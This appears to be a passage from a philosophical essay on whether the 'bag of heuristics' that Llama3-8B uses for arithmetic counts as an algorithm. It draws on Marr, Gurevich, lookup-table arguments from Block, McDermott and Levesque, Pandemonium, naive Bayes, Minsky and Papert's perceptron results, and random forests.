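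Marr did not think that algorithms had to be serial. This matters to a reader who accepts that the heuristics are representations but doubts that they amount to a procedure, because they have no order. "The Philosophy and the Approach" mentions that two algorithms for the same process can differ in that one is parallel and the other serial. The choice may depend on the hardware. Connections are easy to grow in a brain, where they outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, whereas the difficulty of laying wires limits parallel methods in conventional computers.

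Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes more explicitly that the difference between serial and parallel methods "resides at the algorithm level", and he doesn't regard it as a fundamental feature of the computation. In his example, the Fast Fourier Transform computes the Fourier transform serially, while methods based on the optics of coherent light compute it in parallel. Marr calls both algorithms for the same computation.

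Marr had also designed a parallel algorithm. It was the first of his two stereo algorithms with Tomaso Poggio, published in 1976, and it dealt with random-dot stereograms, a type of image pair that Bela Julesz had devised in 1960. To make one, a computer fills an image with random black and white squares, copies it, shifts a central patch of the copy slightly to one side and fills the gap with new random squares. Neither image contains a visible shape, but a person who sees one with each eye perceives a square floating in space. To recover the depth, a system has to work out which dot in the left image matches which dot in the right one, and every dot has many possible matches.

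Marr and Poggio relied on two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have at most one match, and surfaces are mostly smooth, so neighbouring dots should usually lie at similar depths. Their algorithm has a unit for every possible match. Neighbouring units for matches at the same depth excite each other, and units for rival matches of the same dots inhibit each other. Each unit adds these inputs to its starting value and stays on if the total is high enough. All the units update at once, repeatedly, until the pattern settles.

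In Marr and Poggio's stereo algorithm, no unit solves the problem alone, none comes first, and each adds up influences and applies a threshold. Marr nevertheless classified this kind of method, which he called cooperative computation, as "a notion at the algorithm level". His example shows that many local rules acting at once can be an algorithm in his sense. It is weaker evidence that the rules can be as varied as those in a language model's bag, because every unit in the stereo algorithm follows the same rule. Marr and Poggio also derived that rule from a theory of the task, whereas nobody derived the many different rules in Llama3-8B.

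### Formal definitions

Donald Knuth lists five features of an algorithm in the first volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968). An algorithm must stop after a finite number of steps, and each step must be precisely defined. It takes zero or more inputs and produces at least one output that stands in a specified relation to them. It must also be effective, meaning that its operations are basic enough for a person to carry out exactly, in a finite time, with pencil and paper. Knuth describes a sequence of operations, so he has step-by-step methods in mind, but a person could also follow the toy bag with pencil and paper by checking nine conditions in any order, writing down the votes, adding them up and circling the highest total.

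Effectiveness is more of a problem for the bag in Llama3-8B. A clerk given the instruction "if the result is between 150 and 180, vote for the numbers in that range" would need to be told how to check whether the result is in that range. In the toy bag, a list of digit pairs can specify this check, but Nikankin and colleagues leave open how the late neurons in Llama3-8B check such conditions. Their description of the direct heuristics is therefore incomplete as a procedure.

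In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Yuri Gurevich notes that an algorithm may treat powerful operations, such as multiplying matrices, as single steps and leave their execution to an implementation. By the same reasoning, a bag of heuristics for addition could treat "the result is between 150 and 180" as a basic test. But one could also treat "add the two numbers" as a basic operation, which would give a one-step algorithm for addition that explained nothing. An algorithm explains less as its basic operations get closer to the original problem.

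Gurevich's main aim is to define algorithms themselves. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had made precise which functions are computable, but he argues that there is more to an algorithm than the function it computes. He begins with sequential algorithms and proposes three postulates:

- The algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial states, and a fixed transformation that turns each state into the next.
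- Every state is a mathematical structure with a fixed vocabulary, and it makes no difference how one chooses to write the structure down.
- In any one step, the algorithm explores only a limited number of places in the state, and the limit doesn't depend on the input.

Gurevich proves that anything satisfying these postulates behaves, step for step, like what he calls an abstract state machine. The program of such a machine consists of assignments, which give a variable a new value, "if … then … else" statements, and an instruction to do several things in parallel. So even his sequential algorithms can include actions that have no order among them.

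Sometimes imposing an order would make the algorithm fail. Gurevich (2005), in *Interactive Algorithms 2005*, uses Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 0, the answer is $b$. Otherwise, the machine makes two replacements at the same time:

$$a, b := b \bmod a,\ a$$

The new $a$ is the remainder when $b$ is divided by $a$, and the new $b$ is the old $a$. Starting from 12 and 18, the pair becomes 6 and 12, then 0 and 6, which gives the correct answer, 6. If the machine changed $a$ first and then copied the new $a$ into $b$, the pair would become 6 and 6, then 0 and 0, and the answer would be 0.

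A bag with a fixed number of heuristics satisfies the three postulates, provided that checking each condition takes a limited amount of work. The machine can then check every condition and compute the totals in a single step. However, the program must include an instruction to add the votes. Suppose three heuristics support 15 as the answer to 7 + 8, and each carries out the instruction "increase the score of 15 by 1" in parallel. Each would read the old score, 0, and write 1, so the final score would be 1 instead of 3. It also wouldn't work for each heuristic to write the answer it supports to the same variable. Gurevich points out that a machine breaks down if its program tells it to set a variable to both 7 and 11 at once.

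Gurevich also recognises algorithms that are parallel in a stronger sense. One of his examples finds every point in a road network that can be reached from a starting point. At each step, the algorithm marks all the points one road away from a point already marked. There is no fixed limit on how many points it marks in one step, and no order among them. Gurevich says a step of a parallel algorithm can be "wide and shallow", meaning that it can contain any number of simultaneous events but only short chains of events that must happen in order. A transformer, which has thousands of neurons working in parallel in each of a few dozen layers, looks rather similar.

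Computer scientists do not all accept Gurevich's definition. *What is an algorithm* (2012) reports that he and the logician Yiannis Moschovakis gave very different answers to the title question at the same symposium. Moschovakis identifies algorithms with systems of recursive equations and treats machines as ways of implementing them. For instance, mergesort can be defined by an equation on which sorting a list equals merging the sorted versions of its two halves. The equation doesn't specify which half to sort first. A bag's scoring formula is also an equation that leaves the order of addition open, although it involves no recursion and so would be a very simple case for his theory.

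Since the 1960s, computer scientists have also come to speak of probabilistic and quantum algorithms, so Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, now prefers "basic algorithm" for the kind he axiomatised. Geiger and colleagues decline to draw a boundary and accept anything with an algorithmic "flavor" that one can describe in causal terms. Without an agreed definition, nobody can prove that a bag of heuristics is an algorithm. But the objection depends on algorithms having a fixed order for everything they do, and neither Gurevich nor Moschovakis requires that.

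### Computing with an unordered collection

Gamma may be the nearest thing in computer science to a bag of heuristics. Jean-Pierre Banâtre and Daniel Le Métayer introduced this programming model in the 1980s so that programmers would not have to impose an order that the problem did not need. A Gamma program works on a multiset, an unordered collection that may contain the same item more than once. The program consists of rules that behave like chemical reactions. When some items satisfy a rule's condition, the rule replaces them with others. Reactions can happen in any order, or simultaneously if they involve different items, and the program ends when no more are possible.

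A program can find the largest number in a collection with one rule, which takes any two numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x \le y$ and replaces them with $y$. Suppose the collection contains 3, 8, 5 and 1. If 3 reacts with 8 while 1 reacts with 5, then 8 and 5 remain, and their reaction leaves 8. Alternatively, 1 could react with 3, the surviving 3 with 5, and the surviving 5 with 8, which also leaves 8. Every reaction removes one number, so four numbers always need three reactions. No reaction can remove every copy of the largest value, so the program is correct whatever order the reactions happen in.

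A Gamma program could carry out the combination rule of a bag. The rule "replace $x$ and $y$ with $x + y$" adds up the votes for a candidate in any order, and the rule for finding the largest number then identifies the highest total. The only order in a bag is that all the votes must come before this decision. If the search for the highest total began earlier, it might find the wrong candidate. After only the heuristic for odd results has voted on 7 + 8, for example, 15 is tied with eight other numbers.

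A Gamma procedure can act on an unordered collection and still be exact, but it doesn't follow that every collection of rules is a good procedure. Banâtre and Le Métayer's program for finding the maximum is convincing because its single rule is enough to prove that it works, but nobody can give such a proof for the thousands of neurons in Llama3-8B's bag.

### Heuristics that have an order

Take-the-best, a well-known heuristic in psychology, has ordered steps. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described it in 1996 as a way to choose between two options, for example when judging which of two cities has more inhabitants. The search rule is to look at cues one at a time, starting with the one that has been most reliable in the past. The stopping rule is to stop at the first cue that distinguishes between the cities. The decision rule is to choose the city that this cue favours.

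Suppose one city is the national capital but has no football team in the top division, while the other has a team but is not the capital. If being the capital is the more reliable cue, take-the-best checks it first, chooses the capital and never checks for a team. If the cues came in the opposite order, it would choose the other city. A bag that gave each cue one vote would produce a tie, whichever cue it checked first.

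Take-the-best is a heuristic, since it ignores most of the available information and sometimes chooses wrongly. It is also a fully specified procedure, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran on a computer against rival methods. So a heuristic can be an algorithm. Like take-the-best, a bag has rules for search, stopping and decision. Its search and stopping rules are trivial, because it checks every condition and stops when there are none left. Almost everything therefore depends on the decision rule, which in a bag is the combination rule.

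### Does an algorithm have to be right?

Textbooks often contrast algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, with heuristics, which usually give a good one. Nikankin and colleagues draw on a similar contrast. On this view, a bag of heuristics that gets some sums wrong is not an algorithm, however clearly we can describe it.

But whether an answer is correct depends on the function. We can define a function $f$ that maps each pair of numbers to the answer Llama3-8B ranks highest when asked to add them. For most pairs, but not all, $f$ equals the sum. A complete description of the model's bag would be an algorithm that computes $f$ exactly, though it sometimes gets addition wrong.

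This reply is sound, but it only removes an objection to calling the bag an algorithm. It gives no reason to call it one, because every deterministic device, even a cash register with a jammed wheel, perfectly computes the function it computes. The reply also leaves open which function the system is supposed to compute and why, which the computational level has to specify. Nobody would say that a system's purpose is to compute $f$, because nobody would want addition with scattered mistakes.

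Marr also placed guarantees at the computational level. In "The Philosophy and the Approach", he says that separating the levels lets people construct theories stating that what a system computes is optimal in some sense or "guaranteed to function correctly". The guarantee comes from a theory of the task and its assumptions about the world. An algorithm found by trial and error has no such guarantee, but it can still specify exactly what to do next. Computer scientists also use the word "algorithm" for procedures that can give wrong answers. For example, some probabilistic algorithms for testing whether a number is prime occasionally accept one that isn't.

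It matters where the errors come from. A child who knows the school method but forgets to carry a 1 has made a mistake in running the algorithm, and may well get the same sum right the next day. When a bag's heuristics give too little support to the correct answer, the network has run the procedure correctly and the mistake is in the procedure itself, so the network will rank the same wrong answer highest every time it receives that prompt. An account of the bag as an algorithm should therefore predict the model's errors as well as its successes.

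### Why a list of heuristics is not enough

A list of heuristics does not determine an answer without a rule for combining them, and different rules turn the same list into different procedures. In the toy bag, three heuristics fire on 7 + 8, and choosing the highest total gives 15. Choosing the lowest total would give 2, 4, 6 or 8, none of which gets a vote. Stopping after the first heuristic could give any odd number.

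Yetman makes the equivalent point about a map of Toronto. Someone who lines up the map's compass rose with a real compass will reliably find the way, while someone who always lines it up backwards will reliably get lost. The map represents the same streets for both people, but they use it with different algorithms. Likewise, we can't tell just from the range a neuron represents whether its activation will make the network more or less likely to answer with a number in that range. In Llama3-8B, that depends on the neuron's value vector and on how the model adds up the contributions.

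The size of each vote is also part of the procedure, and a list of labels such as "results from 150 to 180" omits it. Someone who had only the labels would probably expect the model to do best on the sums where the most heuristic neurons apply, which is not what Nikankin and colleagues found.

A full statement of the procedure would therefore have to include how to check each condition, each heuristic's vote for each candidate, and the instruction to add the votes and take the highest total. Marr complained that nobody could program a hand-detector after finding one in the brain, which suggests a test for the bag. Researchers could write the heuristics and their votes as a program, without the rest of the network, and see whether it gives the same answers as Llama3-8B, including the wrong ones.

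## Whether a lookup table is an algorithm

A lookup table, which stores one entry for each possible input, could reproduce all of Llama3-8B's sums without containing any general heuristics. To build it, someone would give the model every addition with numbers from 0 to 300, about 90,000 prompts, and record the answer it ranks highest each time. A program that searched the table would then give the same answer as the model on every prompt, including the ones the model gets wrong. Counting the table as an algorithm in Marr's sense would mean that very little is required to be one, but whatever disqualifies the table may also disqualify a bag of heuristics.

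Under the formal definition, a table is the limiting case of a bag. Each condition $c_i(x)$ equals 1 for a single input, and each vote $v_i(y)$ is 1 for a single answer and 0 for all the others. A table for adding two digits therefore has 100 heuristics, one for each pair. On 7 + 8, only the heuristic for that pair fires, so the combination rule still applies but has no other votes to combine with the one for 15. Deleting this heuristic would break 7 + 8 and leave the other 99 sums intact, including 8 + 7.

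### Matching and retrieving

Taken literally, Marr's description of the middle level fits the table. The input is a pair of digits and the output is a number written in digits. The procedure is to compare the input with each entry until one matches, then copy the answer beside it. A clerk could do this by hand in at most 100 comparisons. This description of the table also doesn't specify the hardware, so the entries could be ink in a book or charges in a memory chip.

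The clerk could even look up the answer in more than one way, by reading down a shuffled list of 100 pairs or by finding row 7 and column 8 in a grid. The grid is faster, and the two methods produce different errors. A clerk who strays into the next column of the grid will answer 14 or 16, while one who strays onto the next line of the list could answer anything from 0 to 18. Marr expected different algorithms for the same task to differ in this way.

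Marr's example of addition can also include a table, because a child who uses the school method may look up memorised sums of single digits.

### What the table leaves unexplained

The case against calling a lookup table an algorithm is that it leaves Marr's algorithmic level empty. The procedure "find the input and copy the answer" describes a table of sums, a table of products and a telephone directory equally well. The entries alone make one of these an addition table, and they only list which answer goes with each pair of numbers, information that Marr assigned to the computational level.

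The table also makes very little use of its representations. Carrying works because Arabic numerals separate the tens from the ones. A table for two-digit numbers would work just as well if each number from 0 to 99 had its own arbitrary symbol, because the clerk only needs to tell the symbols apart.

The procedure also doesn't relate one answer to another. If someone changed the entry for 7 + 8 to 40, every other entry would stay the same and the clerk would notice nothing odd. The entries for 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 agree, but nothing in the procedure makes them agree. Whoever filled in the table presumably relied on such relationships. They might have counted on their fingers or used the nine-heuristic bag, but both methods would have produced the same 100 entries, so the finished table doesn't show which one they used.

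These objections are good reasons to call the table a poor explanation of addition, but they don't show that it lacks a procedure. The table meets Marr's requirements for a representation and a procedure. It does much worse on the requirement that a description explain the behaviour, because it can account for the clerk's speed and slips but not for why the answers are sums.

### Block's conversation machine

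The best-known lookup table in philosophy is imaginary. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used it to criticise the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, people can type only a finite number of different conversations, so programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. Block suggests they might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say.

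When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. The machine could pass the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

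Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead. But even if Block is right, his argument doesn't show that a table is not an algorithm. It assumes that a table is one, because it requires that the machine and a person could give the same replies by different kinds of processing. Block objects that the machine's processing lacks "richness", which he thinks may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he can't say much more about it.

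### McDermott on what the table would contain

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that philosophers have dismissed Block's machine without thinking hard enough about what would be in it. He restricts the judge to messages made from the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented words and some punctuation. This still allows about $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ messages at each turn. For a conversation of about 50 exchanges, he estimates that the table would need $10^{17{,}500}$ entries. (His figures actually multiply out to more than $10^{18{,}000}$, but nothing depends on the difference.)

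McDermott then rules out any lookup table that people have filled in by imagining the conversations. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, everyone would call that cheating. Suppose instead that a vast crowd of actors each recorded a reply to one possible message just before the judge typed, and the machine played back the relevant recording. The judge would still be talking to actors, with a slight delay. Recording replies further ahead, even for the whole hour, would only make the delay longer.

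His alternative starts with a computer program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, which he assumes is possible. The program runs in a loop, reading a message, working out a reply from its stored beliefs, and updating those beliefs. Software engineers sometimes speed up such a loop by "unrolling" it, which means replacing some of the repetitions with separate copies of the instructions. McDermott unrolls this one completely. He makes a separate branch for every message the judge could type, works out the reply in advance, and does the same for every possible next message until the hour is up. The result is an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed these messages, print this", which is equivalent to Block's table. Every step of the unrolling is mechanical and preserves the program's behaviour, so McDermott sees no point at which the program could have lost its intelligence.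 He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

This is a serious challenge to Block, though many small changes can add up to a big one even when none seems decisive. The effect on the algorithm is easier to see. In McDermott's example, the original program stores the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and consults it whenever the judge asks. After the unrolling, no store of beliefs remains, and "Herb" appears separately in a huge number of replies. Renaming the husband takes one change in the original program, but in the table it means correcting every relevant entry. The two programs give the same replies by different procedures, so they have different algorithms in Marr's sense, whether or not they have the same mental states.

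### A table for adding twenty numbers

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Hector Levesque imagines a room containing a person who can't add. Other people pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to find each total by following a book.

Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until the last number leads to an answer, which is the total. Levesque says that this person is not adding. He also says that Book A cannot exist, because it would need

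$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$. (The usual estimate is closer to $10^{80}$, which makes his case stronger.) A smaller book wouldn't help much. If it held $10^{20}$ of the answers, the chance that it covered a randomly chosen list would be 1 in $10^{180}$.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains the table of 100 digit sums and instructions for using it repeatedly. To add 7 to 058, for example, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and keeps the 5. Then they look up the carried 1 and the 5 in the tens place, find 06, and keep the 6. Looking up the two remaining zeros gives 00, so the result is 065. Further instructions extend this to a column of twenty digits and then to all ten columns. Levesque claims that someone who memorised Book B would really have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

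For him, Book B differs from Book A because one more page or so would adapt Book B to lists of any length and numbers of any size, whereas Book A has no instructions to extend. The size of the table inside the book doesn't matter to him. A third book could treat digits in pairs and use a table with 10,000 entries, and a binary version would need only four, but he would call both addition.

Levesque then claims that once a table is too large to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the answer together. He offers this as an opinion, without proof, and doesn't consider a system that combines several partial descriptions of the total. His argument also doesn't rule out small tables. A table of 90,000 sums would fit easily into Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion adjustable weights, so the evidence that the model doesn't use one has to come from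 its neurons.

### Three separate complaints

Someone who calls a system "just a lookup table" might mean that it has no algorithm, that it isn't intelligent, or that it can't handle new inputs. One of these complaints can be true of a system even if the others are not.

A system's lack of intelligence isn't evidence that it lacks an algorithm. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone types a sentence containing "father", it might output a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Block calls the program "totally without intelligence", but it has an algorithm and can respond to sentences that Weizenbaum never anticipated. Marr's cash register also has an algorithm without being intelligent.

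A lookup table's inability to handle new inputs doesn't settle whether it is an algorithm either. Levesque says Books A and B both contain "algorithms of a sort", although only Book B can be extended. But the inability does matter for explanation, because a procedure that extends to new inputs must exploit something the old and new inputs have in common.

### One program or one table for each length

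Any function with a finite number of inputs has a lookup table that lists each input with its correct output. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson uses this fact to show that no result about which functions are computable could rule out a machine that passes the Turing Test. Even if a conversation contained $10^{20}$ bits of information, a finite table could cover every possible conversation of that length. So we can't infer how a particular system computes a function from the fact that the function has a table.

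Computer scientists distinguish between uniform computation, in which one program handles inputs of every length, as the carrying rule does for addition, and non-uniform computation, in which each length can have its own table or circuit. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one built to add three-digit numbers can't accept four-digit numbers, and the circuit for four-digit numbers may have a completely different design.

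Non-uniform computation doesn't require a general method for producing the tables or circuits, so it can cover problems that no single program can solve. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But for any finite set of programs, a table with the right answers exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. McDermott includes such a table among the strange objects that we have to accept as possible if we accept Block's table.

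*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) explains that complexity theorists usually measure the resources an algorithm needs as a function of the length of its input. Tables do badly by this measure, since a table for adding two $n$-digit numbers needs $10^{2n}$ entries, which is 100 for single digits and $10^{20}$ for ten-digit numbers. The carrying rule uses the same 100 digit sums for numbers of any length, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to $n$. Circuits can also be compact, but only for functions with some regularity. McDermott points out that the expected number of gates needed for a random function grows exponentially with the number of input bits.

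Aaronson suggests that knowing how to do something often means having an algorithm that can answer a large, possibly unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, someone who has memorised only the 100 sums of two single digits knows 100 facts but doesn't know how to add.

Requiring a physical device to handle inputs of every length would be too strict, though. A cash register with six digit wheels can't add seven-digit prices, but we can still say that it uses the carrying rule, because the same rule would work if someone added a seventh wheel. The toy bag partly passes this test. Its seven heuristics for parity and remainders work for numbers of any length, since they depend only on the last digits. But its two size heuristics don't extend to longer numbers. Two-digit numbers would require 20 size heuristics, one for each block of ten possible results, and three-digit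 numbers would require 200.

### Between a table and a rule

A table can cover many inputs with one entry and still not be a bag of heuristics. McDermott imagines a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall it. Block's table needs a separate entry for every name. A programmer could replace them all with one entry that has a blank for the name and copies whatever the judge typed there into the later reply. McDermott forbids this shortcut because programs that use enough such devices are no longer the exhaustive tables Block described. Even with the shortcut, though, each conversation would match only one entry, and that entry would determine the reply by itself.

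Each heuristic in a bag covers many inputs, and several cover each input, so the answer depends on their combined contributions. Changing the contribution of Llama3-8B's heuristic for results from 150 to 180 would affect thousands of answers in a predictable way, whereas changing a table entry affects one. A bag therefore links answers that a table stores separately, though it has no single rule that covers every sum.

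Some bags of heuristics are closer to lookup tables than others. If each heuristic covered only two or three inputs, a list of the heuristics would explain little more than a list of the answers. A heuristic's breadth isn't a perfect guide to how table-like it is, though. The neuron for divisions with a result of 1, 2, 7 or 8 covers many prompts, but a researcher can describe its condition only by listing those results.

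## Whether a vote among rules is an algorithm

In a lookup table, only one entry fires on each input, so there is almost nothing to combine. At the other extreme, many members of a voting ensemble respond to the same input, and the only step outside them is adding up their outputs. A critic who finds the table's procedure too empty to explain anything could object to the ensemble on similar grounds, since "add up the votes" is no more specific to arithmetic than "copy the answer".

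In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed an early system of this kind for recognising patterns that nobody can adequately specify in advance. He called its units demons and arranged them in four levels. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons check it for features, such as an upright stroke in a printed letter. Each cognitive demon stands for one possible answer, weighs the evidence for it and produces a "shriek", and the decision demon picks the loudest. If the letter is an R, the detectors for an upright stroke, an upper loop and a diagonal leg all respond. The stroke and the loop support the cognitive demon for B, but all three features support the one for R.

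A bag of heuristics has nearly the same structure as Pandemonium. Checking a heuristic's condition corresponds to the work of a computational demon, the total for 15 corresponds to the shriek of the demon for 15, and picking the highest total corresponds to the decision demon's only task.

Selfridge gave two reasons for the design. He thought that handling data in parallel was often easier and usually more natural, and that an assembly of "quasi-independent modules" was easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. These reasons might well lead an engineer to choose a vote, but they don't explain why the loudest demon's answer should be correct.

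### When adding the votes is correct

Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, supplies an explanation from probability theory. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a badly printed letter is an R or a B, and the two are equally common. The likelihood ratio of a cue is the probability of finding it in an R divided by the probability of finding it in a B. If 60 per cent of Rs and 20 per cent of Bs have a gap in the bottom edge, the ratio for the gap is 3. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the letter, so that once we know the letter is an R, finding one cue tells us nothing about whether we will find another, and likewise for B. For cues $e_1$ to $e_n$, Bayes' theorem then gives

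$$\log\frac{P(R\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(B\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(R)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid R)}{P(e_i\mid B)}$$

Each cue's vote can therefore be the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and adding these votes to the prior log-odds gives the exact posterior log-odds. Statisticians call this method naive Bayes. If the prior odds are 1 and the machine finds three cues with ratios of 3, 2 and 0.5, the odds become 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to 1 in favour of R, a probability of 0.75. In logarithms to base 2, the votes are about 1.58, 1 and −1, and their total, about 1.58, is the logarithm of 3.

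In this case, adding the votes can be justified at Marr's computational level, much as addition can in his cash register example. The order of the cues should not affect the choice of letter. A cue equally common in both letters should change nothing, and its vote is the logarithm of 1, which is 0. A cue that doubles the odds and one that halves them should cancel out. Choosing the more probable letter also gives the machine the lowest chance of being wrong.

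Minsky's own version covers any number of answers and takes account of missing cues. Let $f_j$ be the probability of answer $j$ before any cues, $p_{ij}$ the probability of finding cue $i$ when the answer is $j$, and $q_{ij}$ the probability of not finding it. In logarithms, the score for answer $j$ is

$$\Big(\log f_j+\sum_i\log q_{ij}\Big)+\sum_i c_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

where $c_i(x)$ is 1 if the input contains cue $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The part in brackets is the same for every input, so a heuristic that always fires can supply it. The rest is the formula for a bag of heuristics, and each vote is what Minsky calls the "weight of the evidence".

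A language model's logits suit this interpretation because raising one token's logit by a fixed amount multiplies its odds against any other token by a fixed factor. But Nikankin and colleagues examined which tokens each neuron favours and did not examine whether the size of each vote matches the strength of the evidence, so their results don't show whether Llama3-8B's sum can be justified in this way.

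### When cues overlap

The justification depends on independence. If the machine has two detectors for the same gap in the letter and counts both, the odds come out as 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and the probability rises from 0.75 to 0.9 without any new evidence. Heuristics for arithmetic can overlap just as badly. One neuron in layer 30 of Llama3-8B matched two of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results with the digits 005. The second rule adds little to the first, so anyone who treated the two labels as separate pieces of evidence would be counting much of it twice. (The neuron's value vector gives the most support to "5", "005" and "05", but next come "948" and "891", which fit neither rule. Other neurons presumably have to make up for this.)

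Training can correct some double counting, because it adjusts all the weights together and can give each of two identical detectors half a vote. But if each cue has one fixed vote, training can't account for cases where the meaning of one cue depends on another. Minsky notes that a machine without the independence assumption could have a separate cell for every combination of cues. He calls this solution, which is a lookup table, general but trivial. It takes $2^n$ cells for $n$ cues, or more than a million for 20 cues.

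The nine heuristics for adding two digits detect their patterns with certainty, so they don't need probabilities. Adding their votes works as a logical "and". If three conditions each count as 1 when they hold and 0 otherwise, all three hold exactly when the total is more than 2. This is also a reason to add the votes, and it comes from how parity, remainder and size divide up the possible sums.

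### What a vote can and cannot compute

*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), a paper on the limits of voting, opens with a test of whether a figure is convex. For every pair of points in the figure, one rule checks whether the midpoint is missing, and the figure is convex if no rule finds a missing midpoint. Each rule looks at only three points, and the final step compares the sum of the rules' outputs with a threshold. Minsky and Papert call this test an "algorithm" without arguing that it is one.

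They define the order of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number $k$ for which a weighted vote can answer it using members that each look at no more than $k$ inputs. The order of convexity is at most 3. Parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on, is much harder. With two inputs, a vote over single inputs would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $t$ such that

$$0\le t,\qquad a>t,\qquad b>t,\qquad a+b\le t$$

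because the total should exceed the threshold when exactly one input is on and not otherwise. The second and third conditions give $a+b>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, which contradicts the last condition.

Parity depends only on how many of the $n$ inputs are on, so Minsky and Papert average the weights over all rearrangements of the inputs. This turns the vote into a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of inputs that are on. Each additional input that comes on must reverse the result, so the polynomial must change sign $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $k$ can change sign at most $k$ times, so at least one member must depend on all $n$ inputs.

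Members that respond to combinations of inputs remove the limit. For two inputs, adding a member with weight −2 that fires when both are on is enough. Minsky and Papert prove that a weighted vote can answer any yes-or-no question about a finite set of inputs if its members can check whether all the inputs in a given group are on. But parity needs a member for every possible group, and the weights grow so fast that storing them takes more space than listing all the patterns with an odd number of inputs on. One could instead include a member that determines parity by itself, but that would make the vote unnecessary.

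The toy bag contains a small example of this. Its test for an odd result is whether exactly one digit is odd, which is the two-input parity problem. A yes-or-no vote among rules that each look at one digit cannot solve that problem, so the heuristic for odd results has to do this part of the arithmetic itself, by looking at both digits before it votes.

It doesn't have to, however, because a vote among many candidates can do more than a vote on one yes-or-no question. Suppose a rule that depends only on the first digit, $a$, gives each candidate answer $y$ a vote of $2ay$. Another depends only on the second digit, $b$, and gives $2by$, while a rule that always fires gives $-y^2$. The total, $2(a+b)y-y^2$, is highest when $y=a+b$. For 7 + 8, 15 scores 225, and 14 and 16 both score 224. With a separate heuristic for each value of each digit, this is a bag of 21 heuristics that adds any two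 digits correctly. No heuristic depends on both digits, so the combination rule does the arithmetic. Two bags can therefore give identical answers but divide the work between members and vote differently, and the description "a vote among heuristics" doesn't distinguish them.

Another way around the parity limit is to make each member a vote. Minsky and Papert credit this two-layer design to Augusto Gamba. For three inputs, one member fires if at least one input is on, the next if at least two are, and the last if all three are, with weights of 1, −1 and 1. When two inputs are on, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, which indicates an even number. With $n$ inputs, this takes only $n$ members. A transformer can do something similar, because its later neurons use the output of earlier ones.

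Minsky and Papert claimed that joining two votes by "and" or "or" can produce a question that a single vote can answer only if some of its members examine arbitrarily many inputs, even when each member of the original votes examines just one. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 2009) amended their proof. Some questions also suit a serial procedure much better than a vote. A vote whose members each examine at most a fixed number of inputs cannot determine whether a figure on a large enough grid is connected, but a serial machine can do it with very little memory by tracing the figure's boundaries. For a grid of about a million squares, Minsky and Papert's bound is roughly 40 squares of tape. These results limit which functions a vote can compute efficiently, but a procedure can be an algorithm for one function even if it is impractical for another.

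### Forests and the trees that replace them

Computer scientists routinely call voting ensembles of decision trees "algorithms". A decision tree is a branching series of questions about an input, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each answer determines the next question until the path ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. In a random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, many trees vote. Boosting, in the version Jerome Friedman published the same year, adds up the outputs of trees that are each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

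This usage is weaker evidence than it seems, because "random forest" and "boosting" are often names for learning algorithms. A learning algorithm takes in data and produces an ensemble, which then uses a different procedure to turn one patient's details into a prediction. Boosting has to train its trees in order, but the order doesn't matter when adding their outputs. Similarly, Llama3-8B was trained by an algorithm, whether or not the trained network uses one to add numbers.

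Still, the program that runs a trained forest clearly has an algorithm, and it is easy to state. A clerk could follow each tree to a leaf, write down its prediction and count the votes. The forest is also a bag of heuristics under the formal definition. Each leaf is a heuristic that fires when the input meets every condition on the path to that leaf, and its vote goes to the leaf's prediction. In a forest of ten trees, ten of these heuristics fire on every input. None of them explains the outcome alone, since six trees might outvote the other four through six different sets of conditions.

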